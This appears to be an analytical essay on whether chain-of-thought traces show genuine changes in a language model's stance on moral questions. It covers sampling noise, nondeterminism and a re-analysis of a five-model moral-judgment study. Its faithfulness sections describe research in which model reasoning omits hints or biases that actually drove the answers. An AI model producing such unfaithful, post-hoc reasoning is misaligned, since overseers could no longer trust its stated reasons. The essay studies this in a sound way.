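# Whether chain-of-thought reasoning reveals genuine changes in a model's stance

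## What counts as a change of stance

Most recent large language models can write out some reasoning before they answer, and users and developers can often switch that reasoning off or ask for more or less of it. On questions of judgment, such as whether an act is permissible or a law is good, the answer sometimes depends on this setting. When it does, the reasoning may have changed the model's position, or it may only have accompanied a different answer.

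Take an invented case. A user asks a model whether it is permissible to break a promise to a friend in order to work a well-paid extra shift. With reasoning off, the model answers "permissible". The user asks again with reasoning on. The model generates some paragraphs about money and the friend's plans, then the words "wait, let me reconsider", then a paragraph about trust, and then "impermissible". This looks like a change of mind, with the moment of change marked in the text. At least four explanations fit:

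- The two runs differ by chance. With reasoning off, the model would also answer "impermissible" some of the time.
- The reasoning moved the answer. The paragraph about trust made "impermissible" more probable than it had been.
- The answer was already fixed when the reasoning began, and the paragraphs justify a verdict that they did nothing to produce.
- The model responded to a changed context. Switching reasoning on alters the text and format that the model responds to, and that alteration shifted the answer.

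These explanations can also combine, since a changed context might determine the answer and the reasoning might then justify it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested a real version of the case with 100 moral scenarios and five models, and a minority of the verdicts changed. Telling the explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the transcripts are produced, in addition to the pair of transcripts itself.

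### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random. That token joins the text and the computation runs again. The usual conversion is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ(j) exp(z(j)/T)

where T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero the software simply takes the top one. Many set-ups also use nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, for instance, drew 100 samples of reasoning per question at temperature 0.8 with a total of 0.95. Two runs of one model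 on one question can therefore end in different answers with nothing changed between them. The share of questions on which this happens is the rerun noise, and any claimed effect of reasoning has to exceed it.

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text that a model generates as reasoning before its answer. In one question that Lanham and colleagues used, 30% of an imaginary population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find what share of the whole population has at least four. It wrote that 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3, or 7.2%, and picked the matching option. Reasoning can affect an answer in this way because the model computes the probabilities for its answer from text that includes the reasoning, but it may not always do so. Lanham and colleagues warn that sampling the reasoning first doesn't prove that it caused the answer, since the conclusion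 may have been inevitable before the first sentence. They call such reasoning post-hoc.

### Reasoning models and reasoning budgets

Early chains of thought came from prompts such as "let's think step by step". Reasoning models learn in training to produce them by default. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this training for a model called R1-Zero. The developers prompted the model to give its reasoning and then its answer, each inside its own tags. For every question they sampled 16 outputs, scored them, and adjusted the network's weights so that outputs scoring above the group's average became more likely. Half of the score was for a correct final answer to a mathematics, coding or logic problem and half was for following the format, while the content of the reasoning was not scored. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the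 traces grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the places where a reasoning model goes back over earlier text. In mathematics there is some reason to take these words seriously, because a trace that goes back and corrects an error earns a reward it would otherwise miss. Moral questions have no answer key on which to base such a reward. When DeepSeek-AI trained the finished R1 on general requests, a second model scored the outputs. The helpfulness score covered only the final summary, while the harmlessness score also covered the reasoning. Neither score tested whether a reversal after "wait" was warranted.

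There is also some direct evidence against reading "wait" as deliberation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on moral dilemmas while varying morally irrelevant features, such as the position of the instructions. One of them, QwQ-32B, often interjects "but wait", and it changed 26.9% of its verdicts under surface-level rewording, compared with 12.9% to 21.2% for other models. Scenarios whose traces showed checking behaviour under all three ways of asking kept the same verdict 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where the traces showed none. This is a correlation, and hard dilemmas may well cause both the checking and the changes in verdict, but "wait" is clearly not a sign that the verdict after it is more stable.

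The amount of reasoning is also a setting, but experimenters control it only loosely. The requested budget is the ceiling or effort level that the experimenter asks for, and the realised tokens are the reasoning tokens that the model generates. Madur gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a ceiling of 1,024 tokens, and it used 33 on average. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen models that, on some prompts, kept reasoning until the evaluators forced them to stop after 32,000 tokens. Doubling the requested budget may therefore double the amount of reasoning or not change it at all.

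*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the developers trained a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode into one set of weights. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the software selects the non-thinking mode by placing an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's turn, and the model has learned from training examples to answer directly after such a block. Turning reasoning off in these models therefore adds context that they were trained to respond to, rather than only removing the reasoning. Madur points out that even the lowest available setting for Gemini 3 Flash does not switch reasoning off completely.

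### Stance and stored preference

If a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, no single answer is its position. From here on, "stance" means the probability that a model gives each possible answer to a question of judgment under stated conditions. For example, a model might answer "permissible" 70% of the time and "impermissible" 30% of the time, with reasoning off and the question worded in a specific way.

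With an open model, a researcher can stop where the answer would begin and read the probability of each answer label. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *S1Arena-MM*, a benchmark of quick decisions about images, video and audio, and rescale the values to add up to one. When one model was asked whether a pedestrian in a clip was about to cross the road, the rescaled probabilities were 0.27 for yes and 0.73 for no. If the provider hides the probabilities, the researcher has to run the question many times and count how often each answer appears.

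Reasoning complicates the measurement, because the answer now depends on which trace the model happened to generate. Write q for the question, r for a trace and a for an answer:

P(a | q) = Σ(r) P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

The left side is the stance with reasoning on. A single run samples one r, so it gives information about only one term of the sum. Suppose that with reasoning off the model answers "permissible" 55% of the time. With reasoning on, 52% of the traces end in near-certainty that the act is permissible and 48% in near-certainty that it is not. Each trace reads as a firm argument for a firm conclusion, but the stance has moved by only three points. The randomness now enters at some earlier point in the reasoning instead of at the answer token. Counting flipped majority verdicts can lead to the opposite mistake of missing a change, since a stance can fall from 95% to 60% while the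 most frequent answer stays the same.

A stored preference is a lasting disposition in the model's weights to favour one answer, and it should show across rewordings, contexts and reruns. The weights are numbers set during training, and generating text does not change them. Once the conversation about the promise ends, the paragraph on trust has no further effect on the model. A single run can therefore show at most a change within that run. Even if the model answered "permissible" in every run without reasoning and "impermissible" in every run with it, this would not show a change in the weights. They would have held both tendencies all along, and the setting would select between them.

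To claim that a model has a stored preference, a researcher needs the kind of evidence psychologists require of a personality test. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, the psychologist Lin (2027) includes among the requirements test-retest reliability, meaning stable scores when the same test is repeated, and parallel-forms reliability, meaning consistent scores across differently worded versions with the same meaning. Models can lack parallel-forms reliability to a serious degree. Lin cites work by Oh and Demberg, who relabelled the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" and found that many of the models' apparent moral preferences reversed. The promise example provides neither kind of evidence because it used only one wording and one run per setting.

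### Three meanings of "initial answer"

A claim that reasoning changed an answer needs a "before", and researchers use three different ones. They can disagree about the same run. Suppose that further tests on the promise question come out as follows, where the final answer with reasoning on is "impermissible":

| What counts as the initial answer | How to obtain it | Result | Did the answer change? |
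|---|---|---|---|
| The answer with reasoning off | Run the model in its non-reasoning mode | Permissible | Yes |
| A forced answer before the first reasoning step | Switch reasoning on, leave the trace empty, demand an answer at once | Impermissible | No |
| The first answer stated in the trace | Read the trace up to its first verdict | "So it seems permissible" | Yes |

Under the interpretation in the middle row, the model leaned toward "impermissible" as soon as reasoning mode came on. The early "permissible" in the trace would then be a temporary departure from that leaning, and "wait, let me reconsider" would mark a return to it.

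The first two rows describe different things in some models. Lin and colleagues compared thinking switched off with thinking switched on but cut to zero tokens, so the model generated no reasoning in either condition. For the Qwen3.5 models the two prompts are identical, so the two meanings coincide. The prompts differ by one line that sets the reasoning effort for Qwen3.8-27B, and by a flag for the Gemma 4 models and DiffusionGemma. These models were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate with the empty thought. At least about that share of their answers must have differed between the two conditions, and probably more, since changes for the better and for the worse cancel out in the accuracy figure. An experimenter who compared "off" with "on" would have attributed those changes to reasoning, even though they occurred when the model generated none.

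Each of the three baselines has problems. With reasoning turned off, the model answers in a different context. Forcing an answer puts a reasoning model in a situation that may have been rare in its training. The first stated answer comes after some reasoning and may be only tentative. Finding it also requires the full trace, which providers do not always return.

The choice of baseline affects how published figures should be read. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' final answers with the answers they were forced to give before the first reasoning step, on multiple-choice questions of common sense, analysis and science. Models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's traces changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 24% for models with reasoning-specific reinforcement learning and 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned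 models. Many of the imitating models' changes may be departures from something close to a guess, because these models started with their probability spread much more widely over the options.

### Influence and faithfulness

Even when a change is measured well, the trace may not give the true reasons for it. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reports what actually produced the answer. The usual definition goes back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), in which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, or how convincing an explanation seems to people. A smooth, sensible paragraph about trust is plausible, but its smoothness doesn't show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

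For chains of thought, the starting point is a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, which *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes. Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose wrong answers that fit this pattern, but their reasoning never mentioned it.

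Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions. The steps must matter to the answer, so that negating one would change it. The answer must depend on the reasoning and not on some other factor. The trace must include every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal computation. The trace should also follow sound standards of inference, but they relax this condition because a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning accurately.

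The demand for disclosure is contested. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that omits an influence may be incomplete without being false. They planted hints in questions ("a Stanford professor thinks the answer is...") and examined traces that led to the hinted answer. In a single trace, models mostly left the hint out. Over 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while two others stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in metadata, the extra attempts made little difference. Their argument holds for some omissions, but it does little to help users, who normally see only one trace.

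We can ask whether the paragraph on trust influenced the answer, meaning that the probabilities would have been different without it, and whether the trace accurately reports what influenced the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that a trace can be influential without being accurate, and the reverse. They also planted hints, and they tracked the probability of the final answer after every step of reasoning. In some of the imitating models, traces that never mentioned the hint still gradually raised the probability of the hinted answer. In models with reasoning-specific training, the probability was often high from the start and stayed flat, even when the trace cited the hint as an influence, so those traces were accurate about the cause but had little effect on the answer.

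An unchanged answer does not prove that the trace is unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model already held a strong belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when the belief was weak. A changed answer does not prove that the trace is faithful either. If the paragraph on trust did tip the model towards "impermissible", the trace could still omit whatever made the model write about trust.

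## Refusals rerun under different random seeds

In the promise example, one run ended in "permissible" and another in "impermissible". To judge whether the reasoning caused that difference, we need to know how often two runs differ when the reasoning setting stays the same. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this for another decision, whether a model refuses or complies with a harmful request.

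Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Larsen first named BeaverTails as the source of the prompts, then named AdvBench and HarmBench in a revised text. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. A seed is the number that starts the pseudo-random sequence used to draw tokens, so changing it can change the response. A judge model then labelled each response as a refusal, a compliance, or a partial answer that gave limited information with warnings. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the responses of all four models, and Llama 3.1 70B also judged those of two.

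With Claude as judge, the share of prompts that received at least two different labels across the 20 runs ranged from 18.4% for Gemma to 27.7% for Qwen 3. This share is higher than the chance that two runs disagree, because it includes prompts where only one of the 20 labels differs, and it grows with the number of runs. For example, a model that refuses a prompt with probability 0.98 will fail to refuse at least once in 33% of sets of 20 runs, but two runs will differ only 3.9% of the time. The 20 runs also span four temperatures, so they differ in more than the seed. With temperature fixed, the share of prompts with any disagreement among the five seeds averaged 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

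Most evaluators run each prompt once, so they need to know how well one run represents the rest. Larsen tested this on the responses of Llama 3.1 8B, by drawing one or three of the five seeds and comparing their most common label with the most common label of all five:

| Temperature | One seed | Three seeds | All five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% | 100% |
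| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% | 100% |

The last column is 100% by construction, because it compares the five seeds with themselves. The one-seed column is also somewhat inflated, because the run being tested is one of the five votes. If a model is evenly split between two labels on a prompt, a run drawn from the five will match their majority 69% of the time, but it would match the majority of five other runs only 50% of the time.

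The percentages are also averages over mostly easy cases. Llama 3.1 8B refused in 83.1% of its responses, and on more than half of the prompts it received the same label all 20 times. The least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. One of them produced 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 compliances, so a single run is weak evidence of how the model usually responds to it. A set of deliberately hard moral dilemmas would presumably contain more questions like this, and I would not expect single runs to reach 90% there.

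Some of the flips come from the judge. The average flip rate across the 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, and to 17.8% when Larsen counted them as compliance. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses at temperature 0, but the Claude judge still gave mixed labels to the responses for 9 of those prompts. A forced choice between "permissible" and "impermissible" avoids most of this problem because the response doesn't need interpretation.

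### How often chance alone produces a flip

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the first with probability p0 under one condition and p1 under another. Two independent runs differ if the first answer comes up only in the first run or only in the second:

P(differ) = p0(1 − p1) + p1(1 − p0)

If the condition has no effect, then p0 = p1 = p and the formula becomes 2p(1 − p), which is 32% at p = 0.8. So a model with a fairly strong leaning gives different answers in about one pair of runs in three, even though its stance has not changed. An experimenter who asked it 100 such questions, once with reasoning off and once with reasoning on, would expect 32 apparent changes of mind, each with a trace that argues for the new answer. The two runs on the promise question are no better evidence of a changed stance than any one of these pairs, because each answer is only a single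 draw from the model's stance.

Majority votes reduce the problem. A vote of three runs goes to the more likely answer with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.896 at p = 0.8. Two such votes then differ 2 × 0.896 × 0.104 of the time, or 18.6%. With five runs per vote the figure is 10.9%. How much voting helps depends heavily on p:

| Probability of the likelier answer, the same in both conditions | Single runs differ | Majorities of three differ | Majorities of five differ |
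|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 18.6% | 10.9% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 45.6% | 43.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On close questions, even a majority vote of five runs is nearly as noisy as a single run. Reasoning also seems most likely to matter on these questions.

Comparing majority votes can also miss a real change. If reasoning raises the probability of "permissible" from 0.55 to 0.95, the stance has changed a lot, but with enough runs the majority answer will be "permissible" in both cases.

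The raw flip rate does badly on this case as well. Single runs from the two conditions differ 45.5% of the time. Two runs that both come from the first condition differ 49.5% of the time. An experimenter who measured rerun noise only with reasoning off would find fewer flips than noise alone predicts and would conclude that reasoning did nothing. The right comparison is with the average of the rerun noise in the two conditions. In the second condition the noise is 9.5%, so the average is 29.5%, and the observed 45.5% exceeds it by 16 points. The general relation follows from the formula above:

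P(differ) − [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] = (p1 − p0)²

Here the shift is 0.4 and its square is 0.16. The experimenter therefore has to measure the baseline under both conditions, and cannot assume that reasoning makes answers steadier. *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, which gave models personality questionnaires repeatedly, found that reasoning can increase the variability of their answers. Because the shift is squared, a 10-point shift in the stance adds just one point to the flip rate, which few experiments could detect. Estimating p0 and p1 from repeated runs and comparing them directly is usually better.

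### Flips that cancel out

A clear surplus of flips in one direction is evidence that the stance has shifted, because noise alone produces equal numbers each way on average. The chance of a flip away from the first answer, minus the chance of a flip towards it, is p0(1 − p1) − p1(1 − p0). This simplifies to p0 − p1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

The model's stance can still have shifted when the numbers are equal. If reasoning lowers the probability of "permissible" from 0.8 to 0.2 on half of 100 questions and raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 on the other half, the overall share of "permissible" answers stays at 50%, although the stance on every question has moved by 60 percentage points. A researcher who reports only the net change will miss this. Counting all the changed answers would reveal it, because about 68 of the 100 pairs of runs would differ, compared with 32 from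 rerun noise.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) changed only how the server grouped prompts for processing. Across 15 models, 159 responses flipped from compliance to refusal and 81 flipped from refusal to compliance. The 240 flips partly cancel, leaving a net change of 78, so comparing average refusal rates would miss about two thirds of them. In an earlier test on three small models, more flips went towards compliance, so the direction of the net change depended on which models Kadadekar tested.

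### What a seed and temperature 0 hold constant

Using one seed for both conditions does not reliably remove the noise. The sampling software takes the next pseudo-random number in a sequence each time it draws a token, so the same seed reproduces the same text if the prompt and the probabilities are the same. If the prompt or the reasoning budget differs, the match soon breaks down. The answer may be the first token with reasoning off and the six-hundredth with reasoning on, so a different random number decides it. The first token on which two traces differ also changes the context for every token after it, and from then on the random variation in the two runs is, for practical purposes, independent. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls a fixed seed brittle because it works only on the exact same model.

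A seed controls only the random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes these draws from small numerical differences in the probabilities, which depend on the hardware and on how the provider runs the model. These differences can change the output even at temperature 0, where nothing is drawn at random.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen model, with thinking off, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

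The problem arises because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. When the researchers switched to software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions matched, although in a separate speed test such software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Hosted models don't generally offer this guarantee. Anthropic, for example, warns in its Claude documentation that even at temperature 0.0 "the results will not be fully deterministic".

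The effect on short decisions is usually small. Larsen's single runs at temperature 0 matched the five-seed result 98.7% of the time, even though Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical texts for only 73.4% of the prompts. Much of the variation in wording evidently didn't change the decision. Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which a label had previously changed, and 22 changed again under standard software, while none did under software that is insensitive to batch size. But Kadadekar checked 63 apparent flips by hand and found only 17 real changes of behaviour, or about 0.16% of the full set. Most of the others were refusals in different words that the automatic scorer had labelled differently.

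The effect occurs mainly when the leading tokens have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities and found negligible numerical variation near 0 and 1 but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. A long trace probably increases the effect, because the model has hundreds of chances to reach a near-tie before it answers, and one different token can change the rest of the trace.

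Temperature 0 is the wrong setting for measuring a stance, even if it made answers perfectly repeatable. For a one-token answer, it rounds probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 both up to 1, so the large shift in the earlier example disappears, while a trivial shift from 0.49 to 0.51 becomes a complete reversal. With reasoning on, the experimenter still sees only one of many possible traces. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises researchers not to lower the temperature to reduce noise unless they want to study the model at that temperature.

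### Runs, baselines and questions

A comparison that can detect a change of stance needs several runs of each question under each condition. Larsen recommends at least three per prompt, but that advice concerns finding the most common label, and detecting a change takes more. Miller shows how far extra runs help. If n questions each receive K runs, the variance of the average score is

(V + W/K) / n

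where V is the variance between questions in the model's true answer probabilities and W is the average variance between runs of one question. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one run to two cuts the total variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, and after that the experimenter needs more questions.

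Comparing the conditions question by question also helps, because it removes the differences between questions that both conditions share. Wang estimated the gain for pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run each and no pairing, two models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, compared with 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over runs. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so the size of the gain on moral questions is unknown, but the same reasoning applies.

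The baseline should go through the same procedure as the main comparison. If a study compares majority votes of three runs, it should also compare two separate votes of three within each condition. For a question at p = 0.8, two such votes disagree 18.6% of the time, so the single-run baseline of 32% would hide real effects. Alternating between the conditions over time is also sensible. Providers can replace a model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, and if all the runs with reasoning off came first, such an update would look like an effect of reasoning.

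The uncertainty then has to be computed over questions. Suppose an experimenter asks 100 questions ten times each, and the model always answers "permissible" to half of them and "impermissible" to the other half. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for the share of "permissible" answers. The correct figure is 5 points, because there are only 100 questions and repeating them gives no information about how the model would answer others. Miller recommends averaging the runs of each question first, then computing the standard error from those averages.

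Reworded versions of one dilemma also need to be grouped, since their answers tend to be correlated. Miller found that grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. *evalci* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, attributes the increase to repeated sampling of the same item, but the increase comes from the related questions.

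If the claim concerns only one question, such as the one about the promise, the runs are the right unit of analysis. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the experimenter needs about 80 runs with reasoning off and another 80 with it on to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 in the probability of "permissible" at the 5% significance level.

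## Five models judging moral scenarios with reasoning off and on

Madur asked five models 100 moral questions, each three times with reasoning off and three times with it on. Three runs per setting are far too few to detect a moderate shift in a model's stance on any one question, but the 100 questions together can show how often the majority verdict changes.

Fifteen of the scenarios are trolley problems, in which someone can save several people by causing one death. Another 25 come from moral foundations theory in psychology, which sorts moral concerns into areas such as care, fairness and loyalty. Ten are contemporary dilemmas, such as whether to edit the genes of embryos. The other 50 are variations, with 10 base scenarios in two wordings each and 10 more in three versions that describe the people involved differently. Madur wrote all of them, and no panel of ethicists checked them. The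 lack of review matters little here, because the comparison doesn't need correct answers. A bigger concern is that many scenarios are textbook cases that were almost certainly in the models' training data. A model may repeat the usual answer to these with or without reasoning, so the flip rate on unfamiliar dilemmas could be higher.

For each model, Madur kept the weights the same and changed only the provider's reasoning setting. Of 3,000 calls, 2,963 returned a usable answer. Besides a verdict, each answer included a label for the ethical framework that the model claimed to have applied, which it picked from six options such as "utilitarian" (judging by consequences) and "deontological" (judging by duties and rights). Madur then compared the majority of the three runs with reasoning off to the majority of the three runs with reasoning on:

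| Model | Setting, off → on | Mean reasoning tokens when on | Verdict changed (95% interval) | Framework label changed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no thinking → ceiling of 1,024 tokens | 33 | 1% (0–3) | 9% (4–15) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | minimal → low | 532 | 1% (0–3) | 10% (4–16) |
| GPT-5.5 | none → medium | 84 | 6% (2–11) | 11% (5–18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | off → on | 912 | 8% (3–14) | 19% (12–27) |
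| Qwen3.5-397B | off → on | 2,639 | 9% (4–15) | 15% (8–22) |

Across all five models, about 25 of 499 verdicts (5%) and about 64 labels (13%) changed. The order of the models in the table means little, because the amount of reasoning differs eighty-fold between them. The reasoning settings aren't equivalent either. Madur used "medium" for GPT-5.5 and describes the settings as the lightest reasoning each provider offers, but OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, also lists a lighter "low" setting for that model.

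Madur's prompt asked for the fields in a fixed order: the verdict in words, the verdict as a binary choice, a confidence rating, the framework label, two or three sentences of reasoning, and the principle applied. A model generates text from left to right, so if it followed this order, those sentences of reasoning could not have influenced the verdict. With reasoning on, only the separate reasoning trace could have influenced it. Comparing the written reasons with reasoning off and on would therefore mean comparing two justifications that the model wrote after its verdict.

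The framework label also comes after the verdict and probably depends on it. Madur prints ten answers to two trolley problems. The model chose "utilitarian" in all six that call the act permissible and "deontological" in all four that call it impermissible. If that pattern is common, many of the changed labels accompany changed verdicts.

### What remains after rerun noise

Madur also reports that across the three identical runs, the verdict varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the framework label on 4 to 22, depending on the model and setting. These ranges are close to the rates of change in the table, which were 1% to 9% for verdicts and 9% to 19% for labels. They aren't directly comparable, however, because the table uses majority votes, which vary less than single runs.

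Seven scenarios with mixed verdicts suggest at most about five flips from noise. For a question with two possible answers, the chance that two majority votes, each from three runs, differ is at most two thirds of the chance that three runs disagree, and it reaches two thirds only if the model is evenly split. If the model favours one answer 80% of the time on those seven scenarios, the estimate falls to about three flips.

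The single flips for Claude and Gemini are therefore not evidence of an effect, and GPT-5.5's six are borderline. DeepSeek's eight and Qwen's nine are more than noise would produce on average, though the margin is small if these two models also have the most mixed scenarios. The paper gives only the range across configurations, so readers can't check this without the released data.

For the labels, the same calculation gives about 15 flips from 22 mixed scenarios, although this is only a rough guide because there are six labels instead of two answers. Only DeepSeek's 19% is clearly higher. In every model, reasoning changed the label more often than the verdict. Madur considers this one of the more robust findings and concludes that reasoning mostly relabels the rationale. A simpler explanation is that the label was much less stable than the verdict even when nothing changed.

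Temperature complicates the noise estimate. Madur ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen at temperature 0, and Claude and GPT-5.5 at their providers' defaults. At temperature 0, three runs are nearly identical, so a trivial shift in the stance can reverse all three. The temperature may also have differed between reasoning off and on. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the documentation for its current models, changing the temperature has no effect while thinking is on. Madur ran DeepSeek-V3.1 through another company, Together AI, which may have handled temperature differently.

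A better baseline for these models is how often their verdicts change when something that should not matter changes, such as the wording. Madur gave each of the five models 10 scenarios in two wordings, with reasoning off and on. The verdict differed between wordings in 6 of the 100 comparisons, about as often as it differed between reasoning off and on (5%). The numbers are small, but if they show that the models are robust to rewording, as Madur concludes, they also suggest that the models are about equally robust to reasoning.

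Reasoning mode probably changed a few verdicts per hundred for DeepSeek and Qwen. It is less clear that the reasoning text caused these changes, because Madur did not test the models with reasoning mode on and an empty trace.

### The 21 disputed scenarios

Madur's main finding is about agreement between the models. Across all 100 scenarios, turning reasoning on hardly changed agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance, was 0.78 with reasoning off and 0.79 with it on. Madur then divided the scenarios by the verdicts with reasoning off. All five models agreed in 79 scenarios, and at least one dissented in the other 21. In the footbridge case, for example, only Gemini considered it permissible to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five workers.

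Five models form 10 pairs. All 10 pairs agree if the models are unanimous, 6 agree if one model differs, and 4 agree if the models split three to two. On the 21 disputed scenarios, an average of 5.4 pairs agreed with reasoning off and 6.7 with it on. Agreement rose on 10 scenarios, fell on 4 and stayed the same on 7. Madur concludes that reasoning modestly narrows disagreement on contested questions.

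The selection of scenarios can produce much of this rise even if reasoning has no effect. Cases picked because they scored low on a noisy measurement will on average score higher the next time, since some of them were low partly by chance. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose four models always call an act permissible and the fifth calls it impermissible 40% of the time. The fifth model's majority answer over three runs will be "impermissible" 35% of the time, and the scenario will then score 6 and join the disputed set. If all five models answer again under the same setting, the expected score is 8.6.

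Scores also had more room to rise than to fall. A scenario with one dissenter can lose only two agreeing pairs but can gain four. The 79 scenarios with full agreement started at 10, so their scores could only fall. Four of them gained a dissenter with reasoning on, which Madur describes as reasoning manufacturing a split. It could equally be the same selection effect in the opposite direction.

We can test this by selecting the scenarios that were disputed with reasoning on instead of off. The published counts imply that there were 18 or 19 of these, if every model gave a verdict on each. They averaged between 5.2 and 5.5 agreeing pairs with reasoning on, and between 6.2 and 6.3 with it off. On this selection, switching reasoning *off* appears to bring the models closer together, by 0.8 to 1.0 pairs, compared with Madur's rise of about 1.2 pairs before rounding when reasoning is switched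 on. Most of the apparent effect therefore depends on which condition defined the disputed set. Over all 100 scenarios, without selection, switching reasoning on raised the average only from about 9.0 to 9.1 pairs.

The scenarios written in two wordings support the same conclusion. Two of the 21 disputed scenarios came from this group, one about fraud by a friend and one about a transplant. The other wording of each is not on the disputed list, so all five models agreed on it with reasoning off. Two cases can't establish a rate, but in both, changing the wording was enough to remove the disagreement.

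Madur gives several other reasons for caution. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the paired scores gave p = 0.026 for the rise in agreement. But the analysis involves about 20 comparisons, and the result would not be significant after correcting for that number. The simplest correction would require p to be below 0.0025. Alpha on the disputed scenarios rose by 0.15, from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% interval for the rise is −0.05 to 0.36, so the true change could be zero. Three of the 21 scenarios are also versions of one case, and grouping them raises p to 0.038. None of these calculations corrects for the selection, because they all test whether the change differs from zero. After this kind of selection, we would expect some rise even if reasoning had no effect. Madur does recommend fixing the set of hard cases in advance, which would solve the problem as long as the choice did not depend on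 the same runs.

About 21 of the 25 changed verdicts were on disputed scenarios, and the other four were on scenarios where the models had agreed. This means 20% of verdicts changed on the disputed scenarios, compared with 1% on the rest. DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-5.5 made nearly all the changes on disputed scenarios. Gemini's only change was on a scenario where the models had agreed, so it didn't contribute to the rise in agreement. But noise is also greatest on close questions, and three runs per setting can't separate it from a real effect.

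The disputed set is also not quite a set of philosophically hard cases. Madur writes that it includes gene editing, autonomous weapons, predictive policing and torture in a ticking-bomb case, but the full list in the appendix contains none of these. Its only contemporary dilemma is about AI safety and the race to build more capable systems. An average of 5.4 implies that a single model disagreed with the other four in 15 of the 21 scenarios, so many of these disputes reflect one model's unusual verdict rather than a real division among the five.

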